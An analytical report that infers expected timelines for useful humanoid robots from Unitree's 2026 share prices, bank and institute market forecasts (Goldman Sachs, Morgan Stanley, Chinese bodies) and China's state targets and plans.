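V is today's price for the whole company, X is its value if it succeeds, p is the chance of success, and T is the number of years until it succeeds. r is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for taking a risk. The formula treats failure as a total loss, so the average payoff is pX. Dividing pX by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting converts it into today's money.

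Suppose investors value a robotics company at $10 billion, require a 30% annual return and think the company would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded. If success takes seven years, the company's expected value at that point has to be about $63 billion, which requires a 12.5% chance of success. If success takes 12 years, the expected value has to be $233 billion, which requires a chance of about 47%.

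| Years until success | What $10 billion must grow to | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22 billion | 4% |
| 7 | $63 billion | 12.5% |
| 12 | $233 billion | 47% |
| 15 | $512 billion | More than 100% |

The price alone doesn't show whether investors see a long shot seven years away or a nearly even bet 12 years away. But investors with these views must expect success in less than 15 years, because success that late wouldn't justify the price even if it were certain. That limit depends on the return they require. If they required 15% a year, the limit would be 28 years, and the price would be justified by only a 5% chance of success in seven years or an 11% chance in 12.

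The chance that one company succeeds also differs from the chance that useful robots arrive. An investor might be certain that they will arrive in seven years but have no idea which of eight rivals will win the whole market. That investor would put p at 12.5% and pay the same $10 billion as someone who put p at 12.5% because they doubted the technology. Most robotics companies will have to sell more shares before they succeed. If later investors own half the company by then, today's owners receive only half of X, so they need twice the chance of success to justify the price.

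Inferring a date from a valuation therefore requires separate evidence about p or X. Trials of robots in unfamiliar workplaces would help estimate p. Estimates of X usually rely on a market forecast, whose assumptions are also uncertain.

### Unitree's share price and its accounts

Unitree, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots, listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, so investors now price it every trading day instead of once per funding round.

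Unitree offered its shares at 150.8 yuan, and they opened at 1,100. At that price the company was worth 444.9 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics Shares Fall 10%* (2026), or about $66 billion. That was 262 times its 2025 revenue of 1.699 billion yuan, according to the prospectus figures in *Unitree Aktie* (2026). By 15 October the shares had fallen to 404.03 yuan. They then doubled in 18 trading days, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026).

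| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Market value (billion yuan) | Market value divided by 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.8 | 61 | 36 |
| 19 August, opening price | 1,100 | 445 | 262 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 342 | 201 |
| 15 October, day's low | 404.03 | 163 | 96 |
| 6 November | 656.62 | 266 | 156 |
| 10 November, day's high | 809 | 327 | 193 |
| 20 November, close | About 590 | 239 | 140 |
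| 30 November, close | About 811 | 328 | 193 |
| 1 December, close | About 746 | 302 | 178 |

The approximate prices are calculated from the percentage changes newspapers reported for the day or the day after. The latest uses the 8.04% fall on 1 December reported in 联合早报's *中国管制腿式机器人相关物项出口 宇树股价一度大跌9%*. Unitree's sales have grown since 2025, to about 2.35 billion yuan over the four quarters to the end of September, which would lower the December ratio from 178 to 128.

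Unitree published its first accounts as a listed company on 28 October. Its revenue rose 55.7% to 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper. Revenue growth sped up from 48.5% in the first half to 69.9% in the third quarter. Net profit rose 270%, but that figure is misleading because a large one-off charge for share-based pay had depressed profit a year earlier (林, 2026, *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*). Profit before one-off items fell 18.8% to 349 million yuan. Cash flow from operations fell by more than half, to 190 million yuan (聯合新聞網, 2026, *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*).

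Unitree's research spending rose 191%, to 263 million yuan, mainly because the company spent more on embodied AI models and the computing power to train them. The increase of about 173 million yuan was more than twice the fall in profit, so profit would probably have risen without it. The fall in profit is therefore poor evidence that customers are losing interest in the robots. Among private companies, too, much of the money for general-purpose robots pays for developing models that the robots still lack.

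### How a date became a price target

A bank's target for a company's share price can rise sharply when a breakthrough is expected sooner. On 25 October, JPMorgan raised its target for Unitree's shares from 300 to 995 yuan. CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* links the increase to a remark by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that a major breakthrough in physical AI could come as soon as next year. He had earlier said it could take up to a decade.

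Before upgrading Unitree, JPMorgan had been cautious because Chinese robot makers' orders still came mainly from researchers, developers and small pilot projects. Wallstreetcn's *宇树评级从“低配”升至“增持”！* (2026) reports that the bank kept its forecast of Unitree's 2026 sales at about 14,200 humanoids but raised its 2028 forecast from about 41,600 to 111,600. The bank then multiplied the 13.4 billion yuan in revenue it expects in 2028 by 30. Dividing the result by Unitree's roughly 404 million shares gives approximately the new target price.

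The share price target depends heavily on which year's forecast a bank uses. JPMorgan expects revenue of 4.9 billion yuan in 2027, and 30 times that would be only about 363 yuan a share. Nomura, another bank, reached a similar 370 yuan in August by multiplying its own 2027 forecast by 25. The two banks' 2027 valuations are therefore fairly close, but JPMorgan's published target is 2.7 times Nomura's because it uses a forecast for one year later.

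JPMorgan's new forecast also depends less on the arrival of useful robots than the bank's explanation suggests. The old forecast gave Unitree 8% of the world market in 2028 and the new one gives it 21%, but both imply a world market of a little over 500,000 humanoids. Almost all of Unitree's extra sales would therefore come at the expense of its rivals.

Wang's remark is weak evidence in any case. Days after the listing he said the breakthrough was two to 10 years away, and in October he said it was one to three years away. The two ranges overlap, and JPMorgan compared the new range with the 10-year end of the old one. Wang also gains when Unitree's shares rise, though he does sometimes admit problems. In November he said that in precision tasks "the last few millimeters remain unresolved", according to City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors*.

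The bank did have some technical reasons. 中国基金报's *宇树科技大涨，重返3200亿元市值* (2026) mentions progress shown at a physical AI conference in Hangzhou and how quickly Unitree was bringing out a new humanoid, the H2-X. In Unitree's video, the H2-X lifts part of a car, kicks in a car door and recovers from a four-metre drop. These feats need strong motors and good balance, but they provide little evidence that the robot could do an unfamiliar job, which would be the breakthrough.

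### Other listed robot makers

City News Service follows three robot makers listed in Hong Kong whose shares have done far worse than Unitree's. Dobot makes robot arms that work beside people, Geekplus makes warehouse robots and Yunji makes delivery robots for hotels. If news about robots in general were driving Unitree's price, these companies' shares should have moved similarly.

| Company | Offer price | Highest price | Price on 6 November 2026 | Change from offer price | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
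|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 150.8 yuan | 1,100 yuan | 656.62 yuan | +335% | 49% |
| Dobot | HK$18.80 | HK$83.80 | HK$16.70 | −11% | 107% |
| Geekplus | HK$16.80 | HK$33.50 | HK$6.40 | −62% | 25% |
| Yunji | HK$9.56 | | HK$2.68 (a year after listing) | −72% | |

Dobot's shares rose to about 4.5 times the offer price after the company presented a humanoid in March 2025 and mainland Chinese investors gained access to the shares. They later stood 80% below their high, even though revenue more than doubled. Spending grew even faster than revenue, and the half-year loss widened from 41 million to 108 million yuan.

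Geekplus is a more striking comparison because its robots already do paid work in warehouses. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.28 billion yuan, slightly more than Unitree's 1.15 billion, and its new orders rose 35.5%. Geekplus lost 177 million yuan, partly because of exchange rates and research on embodied AI, while Unitree made a profit. That difference is a good reason to value Unitree more highly, but it doesn't easily explain why Unitree's shares were worth more than four times their offer price when Geekplus's were worth less than half of theirs.

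UBTech, whose humanoids work in car factories, had a similar experience. *UBTech Aktie* (2026) reports that the company's revenue doubled to 1.27 billion yuan in the first half and that full-size humanoids became its largest business. In late November its shares were still 62% below their high of the past year. They had dropped by more than 10% on the day Unitree listed, although UBTech's robots were no less capable than before. The drop may have happened because investors who wanted a Chinese humanoid maker now had another choice.

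The stock exchange may also affect valuations. These four companies trade in Hong Kong, while Unitree trades in Shanghai, where JPMorgan sees few other direct ways to invest in embodied AI. The bank counts the resulting "scarcity premium" as part of the case for Unitree's price. It also expects closer official scrutiny of robot listings to slow the arrival of competitors, which would keep the premium high. Regulators could therefore raise Unitree's valuation without any progress in robotics.

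### Is there a bubble?

Unitree's fall started a debate about the whole industry. Chatham House's *Is China’s humanoid robot industry a bubble?* (2026) says the listing increased fears that Beijing's ambitions for robots exceed the demand for them. It predicts that these fears will last until humanoids have their "ChatGPT moment", a sudden, visible jump in general ability followed by rapid mass use. China's economic planners have also warned of a bubble.

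Some people close to the industry are just as doubtful. China now has more than 150 humanoid companies, and James Ong of the investment firm CGSI said in The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’* (2026) that only a fraction will survive. Wang Bing, who runs a humanoid robot incubator in Shanghai, thinks robots may need another 10 years to enter homes, and he calls that optimistic. Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, said in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) that humanoids have to beat machines that already do the job, such as industrial robots in factories and robot vacuums in homes. He thinks a true boom could come next year or in a decade.

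Liu Shaoshan, a director at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, told Global Times (2026) that Unitree's share price in its first days was clearly a bubble but that the industry as a whole isn't in one, because the long-term market for humanoids could be exceptionally large. An unnamed executive at another humanoid company suggested that a rational price at listing was 150 yuan or more, roughly what Unitree had asked for, and said that Shenzhen's robot makers were continuing their research as usual. Morgan Stanley's analyst Sheng Zhong notes that State Grid, China's state-owned electricity network, has ordered 6.8 billion yuan of humanoids and other robots, and that two delivery companies are using humanoids in their logistics centres. She still says commercial use is at an early stage.

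Hardly anyone on either side defends the opening price of 1,100 yuan. The two sides disagree about whether enough customers want the robots for the work they do, and Liu's argument doesn't settle this. A huge long-run market would make X large but wouldn't make useful robots arrive any sooner. Liu himself says investors have already paid for the next five to ten years of success and are treating a general-purpose robot as if it already existed.

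The companies' results support the optimists on growth. Revenue rose quickly at Unitree, UBTech, Dobot and Geekplus, and Unitree earned a gross margin of about 60% in 2025, so its customers pay far more than its robots cost to make. These figures show that there is at least some real demand for the industry's products.

The sceptics have a stronger argument when it comes to who buys the robots. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and industrial uses 9%. A university that buys a humanoid usually wants to study how to make such robots useful. This demand is real and can grow for years, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded. The breakdown is a year old, and a large shift towards factories since then would weaken this argument. State Grid's order may be the start of one, although a state-owned company can have political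 reasons to buy.

The evidence therefore fits a growing industry in which investors have paid prices that assume many more customers than the companies have now. Whether that counts as a bubble depends on how long those customers take to arrive, which the companies' accounts don't show.

### What the price swings say about prices as forecasts

The formula also shows how much investors' expectations would have had to change to justify Unitree's price changes. If investors require a return of 30% a year and changed only the date by which they expect useful robots, the fall from 1,100 to 404 yuan would mean that they pushed that date back by almost four years in eight weeks. The doubling that followed would mean that they brought it forward by more than two and a half years in less than four weeks. With a required return of 15%, the shifts would be about seven years and five years.

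No technical setback of that size occurred between August and October. Analysts told Global Times that the market was correcting an inflated starting price and that Unitree's technology had not deteriorated. For a lower p to explain the fall instead, investors would have had to cut their estimate of the company's chance of success by nearly two-thirds, again without comparable news.

Good technical news arrived during the recovery. On 4 November researchers at Apple presented HALO, a control system that lets a humanoid use skills learned in simulation in real rooms it has never mapped. In tests, Unitree's G1 succeeded in 91% of 360 single-task trials across six settings, and in 70% of 30 attempts at combined tasks in another setting. This is much better evidence about useful robots than a video of a kick, and Chinese reports cited it when the shares jumped on 10 November. But most of the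 recovery came before Apple's announcement. The shares had reached 695.90 yuan on 28 October, and two days after the announcement they closed lower, at 656.62.

Other big share-price moves had even less to do with what robots can do. On 23 November Unitree's shares rose 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (2026) attributes the rise to a government plan that encourages robots in elderly care, new rules that make it easier to buy shares with borrowed money, a rebound across the Chinese market and hopeful statements by Elon Musk and Wang. A week later the shares rose nearly 10% and lost almost all the gain the same day, as 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026) reports.

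The 8% fall on 1 December had a much clearer cause. China had announced export controls on some legged robots, and Unitree earned 43.65% of its core revenue abroad in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial four-legged robots, some of which may exceed the new limits, account for about 10% of the company's 2026 revenue, according to Yicai's *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (2026). That estimate makes the size of the fall look reasonable. The controls reduce what Unitree could earn from its robots, so the fall is not evidence of when the robots will become more capable.

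Unitree's market value also rests on trading in a small part of the company. It raised about 6.1 billion yuan at 150.8 yuan a share, so it sold roughly 40 million shares, a tenth of the total. The opening value of 444.9 billion yuan comes from applying the opening price of those shares to the whole company. A fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can push such a valuation far above what most investors would pay for the whole company.

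Public demand for new robot shares has also been a poor guide. Small investors applied for more than 5,600 times the number of Yunji shares available to them, and a year later the shares were 72% below their offer price. Microintelligence, which makes AI-equipped factory robots, postponed its Hong Kong listing in October, citing market conditions, and went ahead on 4 December. Changzhou Microintelligence (2026) says that the public applied for about 2,543 times the shares set aside for them, while international investors applied for only 1.32 times theirs. The share price nearly doubled during the first day of trading.

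At least one of Unitree's prices in these months must have been badly wrong as a forecast, though an observer could not have told which from the price alone. Investors expected sales to grow enormously throughout this period. Even at its lowest price, the company was worth 96 times its 2025 revenue, and the December price is still about 23 times the revenue JPMorgan expects in 2028. Most of the value must therefore come from later years, though it could come from selling many more robots to researchers as well as from selling robots that do general work.

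Private valuations look steadier, largely because nobody updates them between funding rounds. City News Service reported that in late October, shareholders in some embodied AI companies were offering their existing shares at 65% to 80% of the previous round's valuation. These are asking prices, and some sellers may have needed cash. But the discounts suggest that a high private valuation may reflect what investors believed a year ago, before they had a listed company to compare it with.

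## What do market forecasts for humanoid robots assume?

To estimate X, the value of a robotics company if it succeeds, investors usually start from a market forecast, an estimate of future yearly sales. Banks, consultancies and research institutes have published many forecasts for humanoids, and even for the same country and year, the highest is more than 40 times the lowest. Forecasters disagree mostly about how many robots people will buy, which depends on what they assume the robots will be able to do.

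### How a bank builds a forecast

A simple version of the calculation looks like this:

Yearly sales = (J × s × a × P) / L

J is the number of jobs a robot might do, s is the share of the work in those jobs that a robot could do, and a is the share of possible buyers who have adopted robots by a given year. If one robot replaces one worker, the number of robots in use is J × s × a. P is the price of a robot, and L is the number of years it lasts. Once the number of robots in use stops growing, yearly sales are all replacements and equal that number divided by L. Until then, sales are higher.

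If robots could do 20% of the work in 100 million jobs and 10% of potential buyers had adopted them, two million robots would be in use. If each robot cost $25,000 and lasted five years, buyers would replace 400,000 a year, making the market worth $10 billion a year.

Du and Isayama (2024), in *Humanoid Robot*, a report for the bank Goldman Sachs, published part of such a calculation. They took car manufacturing and four kinds of dangerous work, and worked out how many robots it would take to replace 5%, 10% or 15% of the workers:

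| Work | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 514,000 | 1,029,000 | 1,543,000 |
| Car manufacturing | 434,000 | 867,000 | 1,301,000 |
| Hazardous chemicals | 98,000 | 198,000 | 296,000 |
| Disaster rescue | 89,000 | 178,000 | 269,000 |
| Nuclear reactor maintenance | 11,000 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | 1.15 million | 2.29 million | 3.44 million |

The percentages are round numbers that Du and Isayama chose to test a range and did not derive from trials of what robots can do in a mine or a car plant. Almost half of the robots would work in coal mines, although the report described the robots of the time as best suited to structured places such as factories.

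To estimate when buyers will adopt robots, Du and Isayama compared the price of a robot with the value of its work, and assumed that a robot is twice as efficient as a person. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If a robot costs $80,000 and a worker costs $40,000 a year, a robot twice as efficient as the worker pays for itself in one year, while one half as efficient takes four. Four years is most of the five-year life that Goldman assumes, and this calculation leaves out the cost of electricity, repairs and supervision.

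Household adoption also depends on income. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) estimates that by 2050, 3% of American households earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year could have a humanoid, compared with 33% of those earning more than $200,000. Across all American households, the share would be about 10%, or 15 million robots.

### The main forecasts

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for humanoid robots twice. Its first forecast, in *Humanoid Robots*, put the world market at $6 billion or more within 10 to 15 years. In January 2024, Du and Isayama raised the figure for 2035 to $38 billion, with sales of 1.4 million robots. Eastern Eye was still quoting $38 billion in July 2026, in a report on Humanoid, a London start-up that had raised $152 million without having delivered a commercial robot. Goldman now expects about 6.5 million robots and a market of $138 billion in 2035, according to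 Darth Sahara (2026), in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*, published in September.

In its latest forecast for China, from June 2026, Morgan Stanley expects sales of 50,000 humanoids worth $2 billion in 2026 and 446,000 worth $15 billion in 2030, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

In May 2025, Morgan Stanley's worldwide estimate for 2050 was $5 trillion, with about a billion robots in use. A year later the estimate was $7.5 trillion for the same number of robots, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (Jonas and Zhong, 2025) explains that the $5 trillion is the value of the robots sold each year to replace old ones. If robots last five years, owners replace 200 million a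 year, and the average price has to be $25,000. The newer estimate would require an average price of $37,500. Unless Morgan Stanley changed how long robots last or what it counts, the extra $2.5 trillion comes entirely from a higher price. Jonas warned of "false precision" in such long-range scenarios.

The Chinese Institute of Electronics gives a much higher figure for China, about 870 billion yuan ($128 billion) in 2030. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) repeated it in August, but Ma (2023) had reported the same figure almost three years earlier in *Driven by breakthrough AI, humanoid robots make grand entry*. Neither article explains how it was calculated.

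Other forecasts for China in 2030 are much closer to Morgan Stanley's:

| Forecaster | Chinese market in 2030 |
|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets, a seller of market reports | $2.8 billion |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | More than 100 billion yuan ($13.9 billion) |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | $15 billion |
| Report at a Beijing industry conference, April 2024 | 119 billion yuan (about $16.5 billion) |
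| Chinese Institute of Electronics, by October 2023 | 870 billion yuan ($128 billion) |

MarketsandMarkets' *China Humanoid Robot Market worth $2.80 billion by 2030* gives the lowest figure. China Daily's *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn* reports the Academy's figure, and Global Times' *China's humanoid robot market to hit 10 billion yuan* (2024) reports the conference's figure.

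### What the two Chinese figures would require

At $20,000 a robot, $15 billion buys 750,000 robots and $128 billion buys 6.4 million. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects sales of about 60,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. From that starting point, sales would have to multiply by about 1.9 every year to reach the lower figure and by about 3.2 to reach the higher one:

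| Year | Growing 1.9 times a year | Growing 3.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 113,000 | 193,000 |
| 2028 | 212,000 | 620,000 |
| 2029 | 399,000 | 2.0 million |
| 2030 | 750,000 | 6.4 million |

Smart Analytics Global expects sales to nearly triple in 2026, so growth of 3.2 times in one year is plausible. The Institute's figure requires sales to grow slightly faster than in 2026 for four more years in a row, from an increasingly large base. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts worldwide sales of only a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030.

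The example favours both forecasts because it starts from worldwide sales and ends with Chinese sales. It also uses a lower price than Morgan Stanley, whose figures imply about $33,600 a robot in 2030. The bank's forecast requires sales in China to grow by a factor of only 1.7 each year.

The two forecasts may not count the same things. Morgan Stanley counts only robots that a maker sells to someone else, and leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for the maker's own use. The Institute may also include parts, software or services, but that could hardly explain the whole gap, because Morgan Stanley's 446,000 robots would each have to bring in nearly $290,000 to reach $128 billion.

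Definitions affect other forecasts too. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank put the 2025 world market at about $3 billion. Companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoids that year, which works out to about $230,000 a robot, while Unitree's average price is about $25,000. The $3 billion therefore probably covers more than finished robots. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* reports the bank's forecast of 13 million humanoids for 2035, which counts robots in use but can be mistaken for yearly sales.

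Even counts of past sales differ. According to a report at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, whereas Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide. Despite this discrepancy, the Institute's figure requires sales to triple every year whether the 2026 total is 60,000 or 80,000.

### Which assumption matters most

The earlier example of a $10 billion market shows how much each assumption contributes. The two prices below are Morgan Stanley's 2050 forecasts for poorer and richer countries. The other ranges are illustrative.

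| Change to the example | Robots in use | Yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 million | $10 billion |
| Price of $15,000 | 2 million | $6 billion |
| Price of $50,000 | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Adoption of 2% | 400,000 | $2 billion |
| Adoption of 30% | 6 million | $30 billion |
| Robots can do 5% of the work, adoption of 2% | 100,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Robots can do 50% of the work, adoption of 30% | 15 million | $75 billion |

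Changing the price changes the result by a factor of about three, while changing ability and adoption together changes it by a factor of 150. Ability and adoption tend to rise together in practice, since a robot that can do more of the work pays for itself sooner. A low price also raises adoption, so price matters somewhat more than it appears to in the table.

Real forecasts for 2035 show the same pattern:

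| Forecast for the world in 2035 | Robots sold | Market | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | 700,000 | $15 billion | $21,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | $27,000 |
| GGII, April 2025 | 5 million | 400 billion yuan (about $55 billion) | $11,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | 6.5 million | $138 billion | $21,000 |

Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) and Goldman's latest forecast imply almost the same price per robot, but Goldman expects nine times as many robots. Goldman raised its forecast from $38 billion to $138 billion entirely because it expects more robots, as the implied price fell by about a fifth. The figures from GGII, a Chinese robotics research institute, come from Tallman Robotics' *The Global Market Size Of Humanoid Robots Will Exceed 400 Billion Yuan* (2025).

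### Forecasters assume that robots will become capable

None of these forecasts models how robots improve, for example by estimating how their success rate in unfamiliar places rises with more training data. Instead, they assume that robots will become good enough, in some cases by a particular date. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) states explicitly that its main forecast assumes developers will eventually overcome the remaining barriers to a mass-produced general-purpose humanoid, though nobody had yet proved such a machine viable.

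Most of Goldman's $38 billion forecast depends on sales to consumers. Goldman expected almost all the humanoids sold in 2030 to go to industry, but it expected consumers to buy more than a million a year in "just over a decade", which would be most of the 1.4 million robots it forecast for 2035. Yet Du and Isayama wrote that it was still unclear whether a general-purpose robot could handle household work such as elderly care. Even their pessimistic case delayed volume production of more advanced humanoids by only two years compared with the main forecast. An earlier version had allowed for the market to disappear by 2028, but they now thought this unlikely.

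In May 2025, Morgan Stanley said the technology for a general-purpose home humanoid should take about another decade, and it expected adoption to speed up in the late 2030s. If the technology took 20 years instead, adoption would speed up only in the late 2040s, and most of the billion robots in its forecast would probably arrive after 2050.

News reports often leave out these conditions. Goldman's first forecast included a "blue-sky" figure of $154 billion for 2035, which applied only if the industry "completely" overcame every hurdle of design, technology, cost and public acceptance. China Daily later reported the $154 billion as Goldman's prediction, without that condition. The bank's latest forecast, $138 billion, is not far below the blue-sky figure.

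A market forecast is poor evidence that useful robots will arrive by a certain date, because the forecaster has already assumed when they will arrive. An investor who uses the forecast to justify a high valuation, and then cites the valuation as a sign of progress, has only repeated the assumption. A revised forecast is a little more informative, since analysts may be reacting to technical news. Du and Isayama said that progress in AI had surprised them most in 2023, citing the vision-language-action model RT-2 and Tesla's videos of Optimus, though the videos are much weaker evidence.

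### How earlier forecasts have done

The boom is so recent that few forecasts have come due. Those that we can check, at least partly, were mostly too low:

| Forecast | When | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GGII: 12,400 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025 | April 2025 | More than 13,000 shipped |
| Beijing conference report: Chinese market of 10.5 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) in 2026 | April 2024 | Morgan Stanley expects $2 billion |
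| Morgan Stanley: 14,000 humanoids sold in China in 2026 | January 2026 | Morgan Stanley expects 50,000 |
| Morgan Stanley: Chinese market of 12 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) in 2030 | By May 2025 | Morgan Stanley expects $2 billion in 2026 |

The 2025 outcome is a count by the research firm Omdia, reported in Fortune (2026). GGII made its forecast a quarter of the way through the year, so coming close was not very hard. Its forecast was less accurate on price, implying about 510,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) a robot. The conference report's forecast is more impressive because it got the order of magnitude right two years ahead.

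Morgan Stanley made the largest errors. Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* reports the bank's old forecast for 2030, which the bank now expects China to pass in 2026. Its first forecast for 2026 was also far too low. Unitree and AgiBot together sold about 14,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Smart Analytics Global, as many as Morgan Stanley had expected from all of China in the full year. The 50,000 figure for 2026 is still a forecast, however, because the year isn't over.

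These errors suggest that bank analysts have been too cautious about short-run sales. They provide less support for the forecasts for 2035 and 2050, which depend on robots replacing workers. Morgan Stanley analyst Sheng Zhong told The Business Times that half-size humanoids such as Unitree's G1 could make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, and research and education have been Unitree's main market for humanoids. Interact Analysis attributes current demand to small trials, subsidies and strategic partnerships. Smart Analytics Global partly disagrees, saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of sales in the first half of 2026. But commercial uses include greeting shoppers, so that figure doesn't show how many robots do a worker's job.

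### Forecasts of ability

Some forecasters ask what machines will be able to do, which is closer to what we want to know. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions sound alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Both outcomes require far more than a robot that sorts parts, so the late dates don't contradict the banks' forecasts for 2030.

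A narrower test is more useful than a sales forecast. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a long-running question about the first general AI system includes among its criteria a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions. If forecasters are wrong about this test, everyone can see it. A bank's sales forecast could come true because universities bought more robots than expected, even if the bank was wrong about what the robots can do.

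### Who gains from a large number

Banks also have a financial interest in these forecasts. Goldman's 2024 report discloses that the bank does business with the companies it covers and seeks to do more, and that analysts' pay depends partly on profits that include investment-banking revenue. Across all industries, 62% of the companies Goldman rated "buy" had used its investment-banking services in the previous year, compared with 44% of those it rated "sell". Part of that difference may arise simply because growing companies tend to earn better ratings and also need to raise more money.

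Banks earn fees for arranging share listings, and The Business Times counts at least 50 AI and robotics companies that planned to list in China and Hong Kong by the end of 2026. Banks also use forecasts to support their share recommendations. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June, it also raised its target price for Leaderdrive, which makes precision parts for humanoids, from 269 to 464 yuan.

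The banks publish some of their assumptions, which lets outsiders check parts of the forecasts. Goldman's table of jobs, for example, lets readers see how much depends on coal mining. Banks also publish warnings that don't help them sell shares, as when Morgan Stanley said in May 2026 that humanoid makers could end up with too much capacity. But the public version of Goldman's report is redacted, and Morgan Stanley directs readers to its financial advisers for its full 2050 forecast. Even when the assumptions are published, outsiders can redo the multiplication but can't check the most important assumption, which is the date when robots become capable.

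Financial interest doesn't explain which forecasts are highest. The largest figure for China comes from a learned society. Among firms that sell research or advice, the consultancy Roland Berger forecasts a world market of $300 billion in 2035 in its baseline scenario, 20 times what Interact Analysis forecasts.

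## What does China's state support show about expected progress?

The number of humanoids China sells by 2030 depends partly on its governments, which can buy robots, subsidise other buyers and invest in manufacturers. Ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned firms all support embodied AI and announce large sums. The amount that has reached robotics companies is much harder to establish, because an announcement usually gives a maximum and most of the funds also cover other technologies.

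### Targets for 2025 and 2027

In late 2023 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines for humanoid robots, with one set of targets for 2025 and another for 2027. Sun and Nye, in *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, say that the ministry hasn't formally assessed the 2025 targets. Outsiders can make a rough check:

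| Target for 2025 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production of complete robots | About 12,800 humanoids made in 2025 | Met, on a loose definition of "mass" |
| Two or three companies with global influence | Unitree leads the world in humanoid shipments, and AgiBot is another large seller | Probably met |
| Breakthroughs in core components | Three German and Japanese companies still supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning | Mixed |

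By 2027, the ministry wants a secure supply chain and humanoids that contribute to growth across the economy. Given MERICS's 90% figure for ball screws, the supply-chain target seems likely to be harder to meet than the production target was.

None of these targets sets a level of ability, such as a success rate at an unfamiliar job, so meeting them is weak evidence of how close useful robots are.

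Chinese planners have a fairly good record at raising robot output. According to Cheung's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a 2021 plan set a goal of more than 20% annual growth for the robot industry. Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) puts average growth over the past five years above that rate. Cheung also credits China with meeting its 2020 production target for industrial robots, but the evidence given is the number installed in 2023, not the number produced in 2020. Industrial robots already worked when officials set those targets. General-purpose humanoids don't yet, so this record is a better guide to how many humanoids China will make than to what they will be able to do.

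The latest official figures again measure output. In October 2026 a ministry official said that production had passed 40,000 humanoids by the end of June and would exceed 100,000 for the year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The full-year forecast is twice the 50,000 sales Morgan Stanley expects. The bank leaves out robots that makers use themselves or haven't sold, which may explain some of the difference.

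Cities have also set their own targets. Shanghai aims to have 100 leading companies, 100 uses and 100 competitive products by 2027, and industry output of more than 50 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025). Together with Beijing's target of 100 billion yuan, that is about half of the 300 billion yuan or so that all of China's larger robot companies, including makers of ordinary factory robots, earned in revenue in 2025. The round numbers suggest that officials chose them to motivate people rather than deriving them from a technical forecast.

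### A five-year plan and a 20-year fund

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, lists embodied AI and humanoid robots among the "new tracks" that China should develop from 2026 to 2030. The listing shows local officials and state banks what Beijing wants, but it doesn't commit a particular sum to robots.

China's government groups embodied AI with technologies that are not yet in mass use, which is weak evidence that it sees embodied AI as a long-term project. Its 2026 work report promised ways to increase investment in "future industries", and ECNS's *Embodied AI turned into growth driver* (2026) lists embodied AI among these, along with quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, future energy and 6G. The evidence is weak because a government may also use such a label for anything it wants to promote.

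Local support is weaker evidence of expected progress than the number of plans might suggest. Hannas and colleagues note that embodied intelligence first appeared in the national work report in March 2025, and that about ten provinces and municipalities soon mentioned it or robots in their own reports. If these local governments were following Beijing, their reports were not ten independent judgments about the technology.

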